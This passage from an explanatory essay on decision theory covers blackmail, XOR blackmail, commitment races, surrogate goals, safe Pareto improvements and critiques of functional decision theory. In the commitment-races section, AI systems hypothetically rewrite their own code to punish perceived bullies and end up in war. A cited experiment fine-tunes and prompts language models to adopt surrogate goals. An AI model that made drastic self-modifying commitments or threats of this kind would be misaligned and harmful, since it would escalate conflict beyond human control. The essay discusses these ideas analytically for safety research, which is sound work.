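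The blackmailer might try committing herself to start the program whatever she predicts. If the target then pays with probability *p*, the blackmailer profits only if

*p* × $1,000 > (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000

This requires *p* to exceed 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999, so one refusal in a thousand wipes out her profit. Bob can tolerate far more refusals, because he would lose only a tenth as much by punishing Alice as he hopes to gain from her. The case for refusing is therefore strongest when carrying out the threat would badly hurt the threatener.

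Fiona's policy looks less attractive if the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose that 0.09% of the time the blackmailer wrongly predicts that a target will pay. If Fiona's policy is to pay, she always gets blackmailed and loses $1,000. If it is to refuse, she loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. So she refuses, even with the letter in her hand, when she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her a million dollars. She would pay only if the error rate were above 0.1%. (The paper has her paying at 0.011%, but this seems to be a slip, since refusing would then cost her only $110 on average.)

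Most people would pay once the letter arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an agent who would make an exception then gives blackmailers a reason to send letters. Causal theorists can reply, as they do about Newcomb's problem, that a useful disposition may still lead to an irrational act. Here, though, an agent who acts on the disposition stands to lose $1,000,000 rather than $1,000.

### XOR blackmail

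In another of their cases, an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. It sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true (the logical operation XOR): the house has no termites and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will not pay. The agent receives the letter, which explains all this.

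An evidential agent pays. Given that she has the letter, paying would be conclusive evidence that her house is sound, and refusing would be conclusive evidence that it is infested. But paying does nothing about termites. If the chance of termites is 1%, the two policies compare as follows:

| Policy on receiving the letter | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
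| **Refuse** | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing | $10,000 |

The agent who pays has termites just as often as the one who refuses, and she also hands over $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. The tickle defence doesn't help her, because she pays even if she knows her own inclinations perfectly. An evidential agent who chose her policy before any letter could arrive would refuse, because paying loses more in total, so the problem is that she chooses after taking the letter into account.

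Causal and functional agents both refuse to pay here, but for different reasons. The causal agent thinks that if it had paid, it would still have received the letter and had termites, which implies that a perfect predictor would have made a mistake. The functional agent thinks that if it had paid, the letter would never have come.

XOR blackmail shows that someone can extract money from an evidential agent merely by arranging for her to receive good news when she pays. It is not strictly a threat, since the letter-writer will not do anything to the house. A causal agent is safe from XOR blackmail but gives in to mechanical blackmail, and Fiona refuses in both cases.

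### When refusing does not prevent the threat

FDT does not recommend refusing every threat. Suppose that a threatener demands *D* and threatens harm *H*. The target will face the threat with probability *s* if her policy is to pay, and with probability *r* if her policy is to refuse. Paying costs her *sD* on average and refusing costs her *rH*, so she should refuse only if

*r* / *s* < *D* / *H*

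In the mechanical case, *D*/*H* is one in a thousand, so refusing is the right choice only if it makes blackmail more than a thousand times less likely. Alice loses 10 if she gives in and 100 if the threat is carried out, so refusing only has to make the threat more than ten times less likely. The larger the punishment is relative to the demand, the more closely the threat has to depend on the target's policy before refusing is the right choice. This makes it harder to use the refusal argument to dismiss acausal threats, since people usually imagine those threats with enormous punishments.

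In the extreme case, a blackmailer starts the program on everyone, without predicting anything. Then *r* equals *s*, and Fiona pays, for much the same reason that she would pay for a sea wall. Such a blackmailer loses heavily if even a few targets refuse. But a threatener that loses little by carrying out its punishment might deliberately make itself indifferent to its targets' policies, hoping that they will see they can't deter it and give in.

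Fiona can respond by asking why the threatener is indifferent. If it became indifferent because it expected targets like her to give in, then that decision depended on her policy, and she should refuse. If it became indifferent by accident, she should give in. But she may find it hard to tell which case she is in, and an intelligent threatener can apply the same reasoning to its own policy. It can ask what would follow if its own decision function returned "punish refusals regardless", and conclude that targets who predicted this would give in.

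If a general proof established that a target can always protect herself by settling her policy first, the same proof with the roles swapped would establish that a threatener can always succeed by settling its policy first. Mechanical blackmail avoids this problem because only the blackmailer makes predictions, whereas Alice and Bob each predict the other.

### Threats and hard bargains

An agent who resolves to ignore threats also needs to know what counts as one. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, describe a threat as announcing a harmful act that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in. This covers the blackmailer, who would never publish the information for its own sake. It seems to leave out ordinary commerce, since a shopkeeper who keeps his goods when nobody pays is doing what he would have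 done anyway.

Hard bargaining is more difficult to classify. Suppose a painting is worth $50 to its owner and $100 to a buyer. The buyer offers $80, and the owner says he will walk away unless he gets $95. Walking away from $80 would leave him $30 worse off, and he has no reason to do it except to influence the buyer, so he is making a threat by the definition above. But the buyer is making one too if she says $80 is her final offer, since she would gain $5 by paying $95. If both refuse to give in to threats, they will never agree on a price.

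The buyer could instead compare what the owner does with what would have happened if the two had never met. By that standard neither is threatening the other, because neither is left worse off than before. But an owner who demands $99.99 isn't threatening anyone either, so a buyer who refuses only threats would pay it. Most people would want some notion of a fair price, and would resist demands well beyond it.

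However, reasonable agents can disagree about what is fair. Suppose two AI systems have to divide 10 units of energy, and the second can use only 5. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains, gives each system 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another standard rule, gives each system the same fraction of the most it could have had. The first could have had 10 and the second 5, so they get two-thirds of those amounts, about 6.7 and 3.3. If the first system asks for 6.7 because it considers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fair, and the second follows the Nash solution, the second will see the request as extortion.

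### Commitment races

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) imagined a case of such a disagreement. Two AI systems each think for a while about game theory, then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash solution, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in an all-out war, although neither set out to threaten anyone.

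Kokotajlo attributes this danger to consequentialists, which he defines narrowly as agents who choose solely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's malice created their options. They make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore wants to commit before the others do. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

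The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a similar example. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each can check what the other has done only after a delay, so both may lock in the demand before finding out that the other has done the same. Either could promise to back down if the demands clashed, but the other would then have a reason to demand more.

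The order that matters in a commitment race is logical order, not clock time. According to *The Commitment Races problem*, each agent learns about the others as it reasons, and gives way to whatever commitments it has discovered by the time it chooses. An agent moves first in this sense if it settles its policy before working out the other agent's, and the other agent works out that policy before settling its own.

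Bob runs many years after Alice, but either of them can move first in this sense. Bob moves first if his policy of punishing refusals is fixed regardless of what Alice would do, and she reads his code before deciding how to treat threats. She then pays. Alice moves first if, before reading his code, she resolves never to pay, and Bob works this out before settling his policy. He then spares her. If both settle their policies without considering the other, she refuses and he punishes her, so she loses 100 and he loses 1.

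This gives agents an incentive to commit before thinking much, because an agent that thinks for longer may discover other agents' commitments and give in to them. Becoming updateless does not remove the problem. Kokotajlo compares it to making many commitments at once, and an agent still has to decide how long to think before making them. He recalls that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't commit himself to anything.

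Kokotajlo argues that damaging fights, which are fairly rare among humans, could be a greater problem among AI systems. In his view, AI systems could make far more drastic commitments by altering their own code, others would find those commitments easier to believe, and some AI systems would be harder to retaliate against. He thinks the stakes justify more thought than the problem has received, though he does not claim that disaster is likely.

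In April 2025, the forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) suggested that an agent can resist acausal influence by committing itself before it simulates the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author now hopes only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

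### Yudkowsky's reply from the ultimatum game

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents who act foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. He illustrates the alternative with a version of the ultimatum game in which two players divide $10 if they agree on a split and get nothing otherwise. He considers $5 each fair. If the other player demands $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing, Yudkowsky accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, which is worse than proposing the fair split.

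The same rule can handle any demand above $5. The responder agrees with a probability just below $5 divided by the demand, which gives approximately these results:

| Demand | Chance that the responder agrees | Average for the demander | Average for the responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$5** | 100% | $5 | $5 |
| **$6** | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| **$8** | 63% | $5 | $1.25 |
| **$9** | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

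Committing to a demand earlier doesn't help the demander, because the responder's rule doesn't depend on timing. The rule also works fairly well when the players honestly disagree about what is fair. If the other player sincerely thinks $6 is fair, they still reach a deal about five times in six, whereas Kokotajlo's two AI systems go to war.

A similar rule would make refusing blackmail less dangerous. In the mechanical case, the target could pay with probability 0.999. A blackmailer who started the program would then gain $999 on average from payments and lose $1,000 on average from publication, so she would be $1 worse off for trying. If she started it anyway, the target would lose about $1,999 on average, whereas a target who always refused would lose $1,000,000. However, the target would need a source of randomness that the blackmailer couldn't predict. Otherwise she would start the program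 only when she knew the target would pay.

Suppose the responder limits a player's average gain from an unfair demand to $5. Against a player who will demand $6 whatever happens, she averages $3.33, but would get $4 by always agreeing. Her rule pays off only if enough players adjust their demands to it. Some may not, because they can reason that giving way to a responder's idea of fairness would weaken their own bargaining position. Their reasons for holding firm would then be much the same as the responder's reasons for following her rule.

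The rule also takes the fair amount as given, and it covers only one simple game. Wei Dai, who has thought about commitment races on and off since 2009, says he does not know how to generalise Yudkowsky's reasoning or build it into a decision theory, even informally. He thinks the solution might be that everyone tries to win the races as cleverly as possible, or some messy mixture of racing and cooperating. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a basic structural problem he can't resolve. He said he had been describing properties a solution would need, not deriving one from first principles.

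### Making failed threats less harmful

Agents may not agree on what is fair, so it makes sense to limit the harm when they don't. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 research agenda, two AI systems submit programs to negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands 50% and the other 80%, and because the demands clash, the second sets off a doomsday device. Suppose each program also has a clause that commits its side to fight for control without doomsday devices if the demands clash and the other program has the same clause. The systems make the same demands and still fight, but both prefer this to the original outcome.

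*Surrogate goals* apply the same idea to threats. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless the owner leaves the local market. The owner has delegated the decision to an AI agent and made it care as much about the rival burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she follows through, she loses $100 and the owner loses nothing.

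Unlike a policy of never giving in, a surrogate goal leaves the threatener no worse off, so she has no reason to resist it. It also doesn't require anyone to judge whether her demand is fair. But she has no particular reason to switch from the original threat to one against the surrogate goal. To give her one, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat, though this could change how it bargains with someone who has overlooked the surrogate goal.

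They also tested whether language models could adopt such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, a threat to burn money at the same cost, and a pointless threat. They compared how often a model gave in to the burning threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. Instructing the model to adopt the goal worked much worse than the alternatives. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, brought the two rates closest together. A three-step method did nearly as well. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a burning threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original.

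The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for reasons unrelated to any threat, it changed the models' behavior by at most about 1–5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were old by 2026 standards. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to write prompts to correct both tendencies. The experiment shows that a model can treat two threats alike, but it did not test whether a threatener would believe this and switch to the harmless one.

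Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study *token games*. The players first play a game that has no consequences of its own, having committed themselves to act in the real game according to how it turns out. In their version of Chicken, the second player also has a third option, conceding, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. She would never normally choose it, because swerving is always better for her. But if they agree to use it and divide the 8 between them, and to replace most crashes with both swerving, they can create a token game with better payoffs:

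| First player, second player | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare, dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Dare, swerve** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **Swerve, dare** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Swerve, swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the token game is half the original plus 2.5, so the two games are strategically equivalent and the players should approach them in the same way. Each player can therefore prefer the token game without knowing who would have won the original. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player and found that allowing payments between players made improvements of this kind much more common and larger. But payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on an improvement, because they could now argue over how to share the gains.

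An agent that expects a safe Pareto improvement to soften any conflict may also demand more, much as an insured driver may take more risks. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, other agents will therefore take part only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands, and it is still unclear exactly what they would require. Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making its other bargaining commitments.

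Agents who can never contact each other have little use for token games with payments, which require joint commitments and a way to transfer something of value. A surrogate goal might still work without contact, but only if the threatener could predict that the target had one.

### Norms among many agents

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that a civilisation should ask what a whole population of civilisations would find broadly agreeable, rather than fixate on one distant agent that might treat it badly, as in Roko's scenario. He thinks it is wrong to picture acausal interaction as two agents dealing only with each other, as Alice and Bob do. On his account, some of the agreements that civilisations reach by reasoning about one another will be general norms rather than individual trades.

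Critch expects norms about respecting boundaries to be especially common, because every living thing or society needs some separation from its surroundings. He compares them to the rule that people should get your consent before entering your home. Between civilisations, a similar norm would require aliens to get our consent before visiting Earth or filling our part of the universe with copies of themselves. Civilisations could also support a norm by refusing certain kinds of trade, as countries do with an embargo.

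Extortion seems clearly to violate such norms, since the threatener imposes itself on a target who never agreed to deal with it. Other agents who predicted the extortion could refuse to trade with the threatener. If Bob lost six trades like the stargazer's, each worth 2, he would lose more than the 10 he gained from Alice. This gives a threatener a reason to stop even if its targets would give in, a case that the argument from refusal alone does not cover.

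Critch does not argue at length that distant civilisations would agree on norms about boundaries, and nobody has worked out what the members of such a society would want. He also doubts the norms are compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically, and notes that humans often break similar norms.

Even if powerful agents adopted a norm against extortion, it might not cover humans. An embargo matters to an agent only if it wants something from those who impose it, and present-day humans have little to offer or withhold from a distant superintelligence. Dai imagines a top tier of rational superintelligences that cooperate with one another and exploit everyone else they can. But no agent can be certain that nothing more powerful exists, so even very powerful agents might prefer a norm that protects the weak. It is unclear how much this would restrain them, since an agent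 has less to gain from such a norm the more likely it is to be near the top.

A threatener gains only from targets who change their behavior in response, so being outside the norms would not by itself make humans worth threatening. But Dai thinks that humans are quite bad at resisting threats. He cites people who obey religions out of fear of hell and governments that negotiate with terrorists. He also worries that AI systems that learn from humans, or defer to them on such questions, could be no better than humans at resisting threats.

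## How far do the decisions of two different minds depend on each other?

The stargazer plants trees because the gardener uses the same computation to decide the same question, and Bob can threaten Alice because her prediction and his later act come from the same code. Both stories assume this link, which is reasonable for an exact copy or a predictor who runs one. But minds that developed in different regions of the universe will share at most some of their reasoning, and anyone who hopes to trade with a stranger needs to estimate how much.

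Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if a model of an agent is imperfect, the dependence between their decisions is weaker but still exists. For example, one calculator's display is still good evidence about another's, even though a cosmic ray might have hit one of the circuits. This is plausible for calculators because we know what function both are meant to perform. Critics doubt that two minds, or even two calculators, have such a definite function in common.

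### When do two machines run the same computation?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill compares our calculator with a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. If people in the foreign country use the sign to mark positive numbers, the calculators run the same algorithm in different notations. MacAskill thinks no deeper fact determines which description is right. On this view, whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's own algorithm would also depend on how people interpret its symbols, and functional decision theory would recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem under one interpretation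 and both boxes under another.

The example may show less than that. On either reading, someone who sees one display knows what the other will show. The stargazer needs this kind of connection with the gardener, and it doesn't matter to her whether their algorithms count as identical.

But MacAskill expects looser notions of dependence to run into the same trouble, and he gives a harder case. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs an algorithm if there is a mapping from its states to the algorithm's states. Many such mappings can exist, so a great many processes run many algorithms at once. Part of the American economy might happen to match FDT's algorithm state for state. An agent who imagined her algorithm returning a different answer would then have to imagine a different economy too, and might choose her boxes based on how the economy would differ.

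In comments on the post, Abram Demski, who works on decision theory, agreed that a good account must exclude the economy, but argued that other people need such an account too. Anyone who thinks suffering depends on which computations a brain performs assumes there is a fact about which ones it performs. He also suggested that dependence might be partly subjective, as probabilities are for a Bayesian, though he admitted that less indeterminacy is better.

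One could also require the mapping to be useful for prediction. An observer can write down the rule that translates between the two calculators before either has done any arithmetic. To match the economy to an algorithm, she would probably have to work out what both do first, so the match would not help her predict either one. This criterion would exclude the economy, but it is only a sketch and would be difficult to apply to real programs. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask how an agent can recognise its own algorithm when it is written in an unfamiliar programming language or deliberately obscured.

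Many predictors don't use an algorithm like the agent's. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. On the most natural reading, FDT treats this as only a statistical correlation and takes both boxes. He thinks this deprives FDT of much of its motivation, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

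Demski had some sympathy with this, but thought it less clear that anyone should take one box against such a crude predictor. He also thought that some dependence might remain. Suppose that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children and that it shaped how they think about boxes. If one of them imagines deciding differently, they should perhaps imagine the rest of the 10% deciding differently too. That would shift the Scottish average slightly, though maybe not enough to change the prediction. If the stargazer and the gardener share only a small part of their reasoning, the link between their decisions may be just as weak.

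MacAskill also objects that FDT's recommendations change too suddenly. He starts with a physical condition that makes people inclined to take one box and also puts money in the box. Under FDT, people should take both boxes. He then adds an onlooker who examines the condition and fills the box for anyone it expects to take only one. Under FDT, people should now take one. The onlooker can understand less and less of what it is doing across a series of cases between these two, and at some point a tiny change reverses the recommendation. Demski answered that any theory of expected utility has such points, since an option worth 0.999 loses to one worth 1. This answer is good if dependence fades gradually along the series, but poor if dependence is all or nothing, as talk of "running the same algorithm" tends to suggest.

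### The bomb in the left-hand box

In Bomb, MacAskill's best-known case, the link exists, and the question is whether it should matter. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her and put the bomb there because it expected her to take the right-hand box. It left a note explaining this. If it had expected her to take the left-hand box, it would have kept that box empty. The predictor makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases.

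Under FDT, she should take the left-hand box, because if her decision function returned "left", the simulation would have returned it too, and there would be no bomb. But she can see the bomb, and MacAskill says that taking the box violates the basic principle that someone who is certain of each option's outcome should choose the one with the highest payoff.

Demski replied that agents who would go left almost never face a bomb. Judged before the prediction, going left carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death and otherwise costs nothing, whereas going right costs $100 nearly every time. By that standard, going left is better unless the agent would pay more than $100 trillion trillion to avoid burning to death. He compared the agent to a gambler who loses a bet at overwhelmingly favourable odds and then calls the bet irrational.

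MacAskill doubts that choices should depend on what an agent believed beforehand. In his example, someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since discovered that she prefers hummus should order hummus. Demski pointed out that her best policy was always to order whichever she turned out to like. That answers the sandwich example, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks a person looking at a bomb should not care how her policy does in worlds she isn't in. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, has a similar objection about blackmail. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he calls it insane to refuse a blackmailer $1 when the alternative is ruin, but concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

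Another commenter noticed that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left-hand box, it would have gone left, so an agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake, and she should go right under UDT too. If it saw a bomb, she may be the simulation. A selfish person would still go right, because a simulation ends whatever it chooses, while a real person who goes left burns. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, since it ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". Humans probably are selfish in this way, so the theory may fit them badly.

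FDT's recommendation to go left in Bomb also depends on the predictor being extraordinarily accurate. If the predictor were wrong 1% of the time, going left would be the better policy only for someone who would pay less than about $10,000 to avoid burning to death, so FDT would recommend that nearly everyone go right.

### Supposing that a program does what it does not do

To compare her options, an agent following FDT has to suppose that her decision function returns outputs that it does not return. If the function is deterministic, these suppositions are mathematically false, like 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,337, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

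Schwarz observes that mathematicians often reason from impossible suppositions and accept whatever follows, as when they suppose that there is a largest prime in order to derive a contradiction. By that standard, it is true that if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty, but it is equally true that the box would contain a million dollars, or that it would contain a round square. MacAskill instead tries to picture the nearest world in which a sum has a different answer. He thinks its laws of nature would be so different from ours that it might have no atoms, so picturing it doesn't help someone choose between boxes.

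Schwarz also doubts that the agent's beliefs would remain coherent. While supposing the false output, she presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false, so her degrees of belief break the laws of probability. He also asks whether she may imagine FDT's output changing in this problem while holding fixed its output in a different problem. For the stargazer, the answer determines whose decisions change along with hers. It might be only agents with a spare field and mirror-image payoffs, or everyone who has ever considered a trade.

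Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians can reason sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The stargazer is in a similar position until she finishes deliberating, and she only needs to answer narrow questions about how others' actions would vary with hers.

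Demski argues that causal theorists face the problem too, because if physics is ultimately mathematics, a claim about what would happen physically is also a claim about mathematics. He adds that a robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself might more easily learn that it controls both players than that they run on separate computers. Schwarz doesn't accept that causal theorists need impossible worlds. He thinks that when they consider taking one box, they imagine a possible world in which the agent's decision function recommends doing so.

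He wonders why FDT doesn't also use a supposition that could be true, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses this". Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a related proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They reject it because the predictor studied the function she actually has. To make the prediction match her choice, she would have to imagine the predictor treating her actual function as though it behaved like the different one, which brings back the original problem.

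Schwarz's suggestion may do better in Newcomb's problem, since a predictor who had examined a different kind of person would have seen something different. But it doesn't help the stargazer. If she had been a different kind of agent, the gardener would still have been the same, because no effect of the difference would ever have reached him. To imagine him changing too, she has to suppose something about the reasoning they share, which brings back the mathematical supposition.

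Dependence that reaches too far can also leave an agent worse off. In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, he would probably never have been born, which he considers worse than misery. Under FDT he should therefore have children, whereas a causal agent in his place stays childless and has a much better life. A commenter objected that if each generation's decision were certain to match the last, the story would imply an endless regress of miserable ancestors. Schwarz replied that he needs only a significant probability of a match.

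### The five-and-ten problem

The trouble with impossible suppositions appears even in a choice between a $5 note and a $10 note. Suppose a program knows its own code and the code of its surroundings. It searches for proofs about what it would get if it took each note, and takes the note with the higher proven value. The first proof it finds is of this sentence:

*If the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0.*

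The program takes the $5, so the first half of the sentence is true. The second half is also true, because formal logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false, and the program never takes the $10. The proof contains no mistake, but it is *spurious* because it doesn't show what the $10 note is worth.

Such a proof can exist because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this sentence is provable, then it is true" can also prove the sentence itself. The reasoning in the last paragraph establishes that conditional statement, provided that the program acts on this proof before finding a better one. The system can formalize that reasoning, so it proves the sentence, and the program leaves $10 on the table.

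Acausal trade is vulnerable to the same error. Suppose that the stargazer's decision always matches the gardener's, and that she chooses by searching for proofs. She might prove that she gets 0 if she keeps her field and −1 if she gives it up. She would then keep her field, and he would keep his. Both statements would be true, the second only because she doesn't give up her field. She would have rejected a trade worth 2 to her because of a valid proof.

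Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that avoids this particular problem. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, checking whether the standard axioms of arithmetic prove that some policy leads to each outcome, and returns the first policy for which this is provable. With the two notes, it checks the $10 outcome first, finds that taking the $10 note leads to it, and stops before a spuriously low estimate can affect the choice. It also cannot return a policy that the axioms prove it does not return, because the axioms would then have proved something false.

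The procedure loses this protection when it evaluates a program other than itself. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always outputs "Low", in a setting where "High", "Med" and "Low" are worth 3, 2 and 1. The axioms imply that the program never outputs "Med", so they also imply that outputting "Med" would be worth 3, and the procedure may pick "Med" as the program's best option.

The procedure also needs an unlimited ability to check whether proofs exist, and it works only where the outcome of a good policy can be proved. If the outcome depends on chance, the procedure would have to calculate expected utility given that the program produces an output it does not actually produce. That event has probability zero, and standard probability theory doesn't define probabilities conditional on such an event. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that nobody has a satisfactory theory of logical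 counterfactuals, and are not certain that one exists.

### How could an agent find out which decisions are linked?

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate two ideas that FDT combines, updatelessness and a logical rather than physical notion of causation. They illustrate the second with two agents compiled from the same source code. A physical intervention changes the compiled code in only one agent, while a logical intervention changes how the source code compiles everywhere and so affects both. A version of CDT that is updateless but keeps physical causation takes one box in Newcomb's problem but still defects against its twin. Cooperation with the twin therefore depends on the logical notion, at least for agents who reason by intervening.

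A causal agent could, in principle, learn what she needs to know by finding many similar agents who face her problem, assigning their acts at random and recording what happens. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can describe a corresponding experiment for logical interventions. FDT therefore has an "epistemic problem" because there is no account, even in principle, of how its followers could learn what they need to know. MacDermott and colleagues think that solving it would take something like a formal theory of logical causality. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged the same gap in 2017.

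MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an updateless version of EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It requires only correlations, which an agent can learn by watching others in her position, and it seems to differ from FDT only on problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined. The stargazer, though, has no records of how agents in unconnected regions choose, so she has to get the correlations from a theory about how minds work.

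*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) also uses conditional expectations. Its agent calculates expected utility given a sentence in the agent's internal language that means "I do *a*". Until the agent has worked out its policy, this sentence is neither a contradiction nor a tautology from its point of view, so it can assign the sentence a probability. This makes it clearer what a deliberating agent is supposing, but it doesn't specify how another mind's decision should vary with the agent's own, because the formalism takes the agent's prior probabilities as given.

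They are mainly interested in when an agent has no wish to modify itself. They prove that an updateless agent that chooses a whole policy at once never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, if payoffs depend only on the agent's outward behavior. They present their results as preliminary sketches.

An agent can fail to coordinate even with itself if its input differs slightly between two decisions. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, has its memory of the choice erased, is told that it is now on its second turn, and presses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. The original version of UDT chooses an act for one observation at a time, and "first turn" and "second turn" are different observations. If the agent's prior treats the two choices as independent and gives green less than a one in three chance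 on the other turn, the agent presses red.

### How much dependence is enough?

Suppose somebody had solved these problems and could tell the stargazer how the gardener's decision varies with hers. Let *p* be the probability that he gives if she gives, and *q* the probability that he gives if she keeps. As before, she should give if

*p* − *q* > 1/3

Only the size of the increase in his chance of giving matters to her, so raising it from 5% to 40% is worth as much as raising it from 60% to 95%.

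The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of $10, $15, $1 and $0 is different. Cooperating is worth 10*p* dollars and defecting is worth 15*q* + (1 − *q*), so cooperation requires

*p* > 0.1 + 1.4*q*

If the players match with the same probability whichever act she chooses, this gives the threshold of 62.5%. In general, the *p* she needs rises quickly with *q*:

| Chance that the other cooperates if she defects | Chance needed if she cooperates |
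|---|---|
| **0%** | more than 10% |
| **20%** | more than 38% |
| **40%** | more than 66% |
| **60%** | more than 94% |
| **65%** | no chance is high enough |

A weak link between two players' decisions can justify one player cooperating when the other would otherwise almost certainly defect. But if the other player is at least 65% likely to cooperate even when she defects, she does better by defecting, even if her cooperation would guarantee the other's.

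Two people who toss coins match half the time, so a 62.5% chance of matching is a weaker connection than it sounds. Suppose the other player's decision follows the stargazer's with probability *s* and is otherwise a coin toss. Their decisions match with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, which reaches 62.5% when *s* is only 25%. The stargazer needs *s* to be above a third.

Soares and Fallenstein discuss an opponent who makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, slightly better than the 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 from defecting. The link is easy to represent here because the opponent's rule refers directly to the agent. Soares and Fallenstein think it is much harder to say what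 happens to an opponent who only reasons similarly, or who relies on an imperfect model of the agent.

The length of the reasoning probably matters too. Suppose two minds work through the same argument, with a 5% chance at each step that they diverge, after which their decisions are independent. The chance that they haven't diverged is about 60% after ten steps and below a third after 22, which is too low for the stargazer's trade. Real minds don't diverge at a fixed rate, and some disagreements don't affect the conclusion. But if the model is even roughly right, strangers are more likely to be linked through a short argument than a long one.

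### Experiments with people

Hofstadter had twenty friends play a prisoner's dilemma in which each made a single choice that applied against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If a defector met a cooperator, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each player would have earned $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. A player who treated their own choice as evidence of what the others would choose would have needed a probability above 5/7, or about 71%, that another player's choice matched theirs in order to cooperate.

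Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector received $43 and each cooperator $15. Most of the group, whom Hofstadter considered clever, did not reason superrationally or did not trust the others to. The result is weak evidence about whether their decisions depended on one another. Each cooperator faced five cooperators among nineteen opponents and each defector faced six, but only because nobody played against themselves. Everyone played the same group, so the game could not have shown whether cooperators tend to be paired with other cooperators.

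In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published an experiment on how people respond to learning the other player's choice. Eighty Princeton undergraduates each played forty games on a computer, supposedly against a different student each time. Some of the games were prisoner's dilemmas, each of which came in three versions. Before choosing, the player learned that the opponent had cooperated, learned that the opponent had defected, or learned nothing about the opponent's choice.

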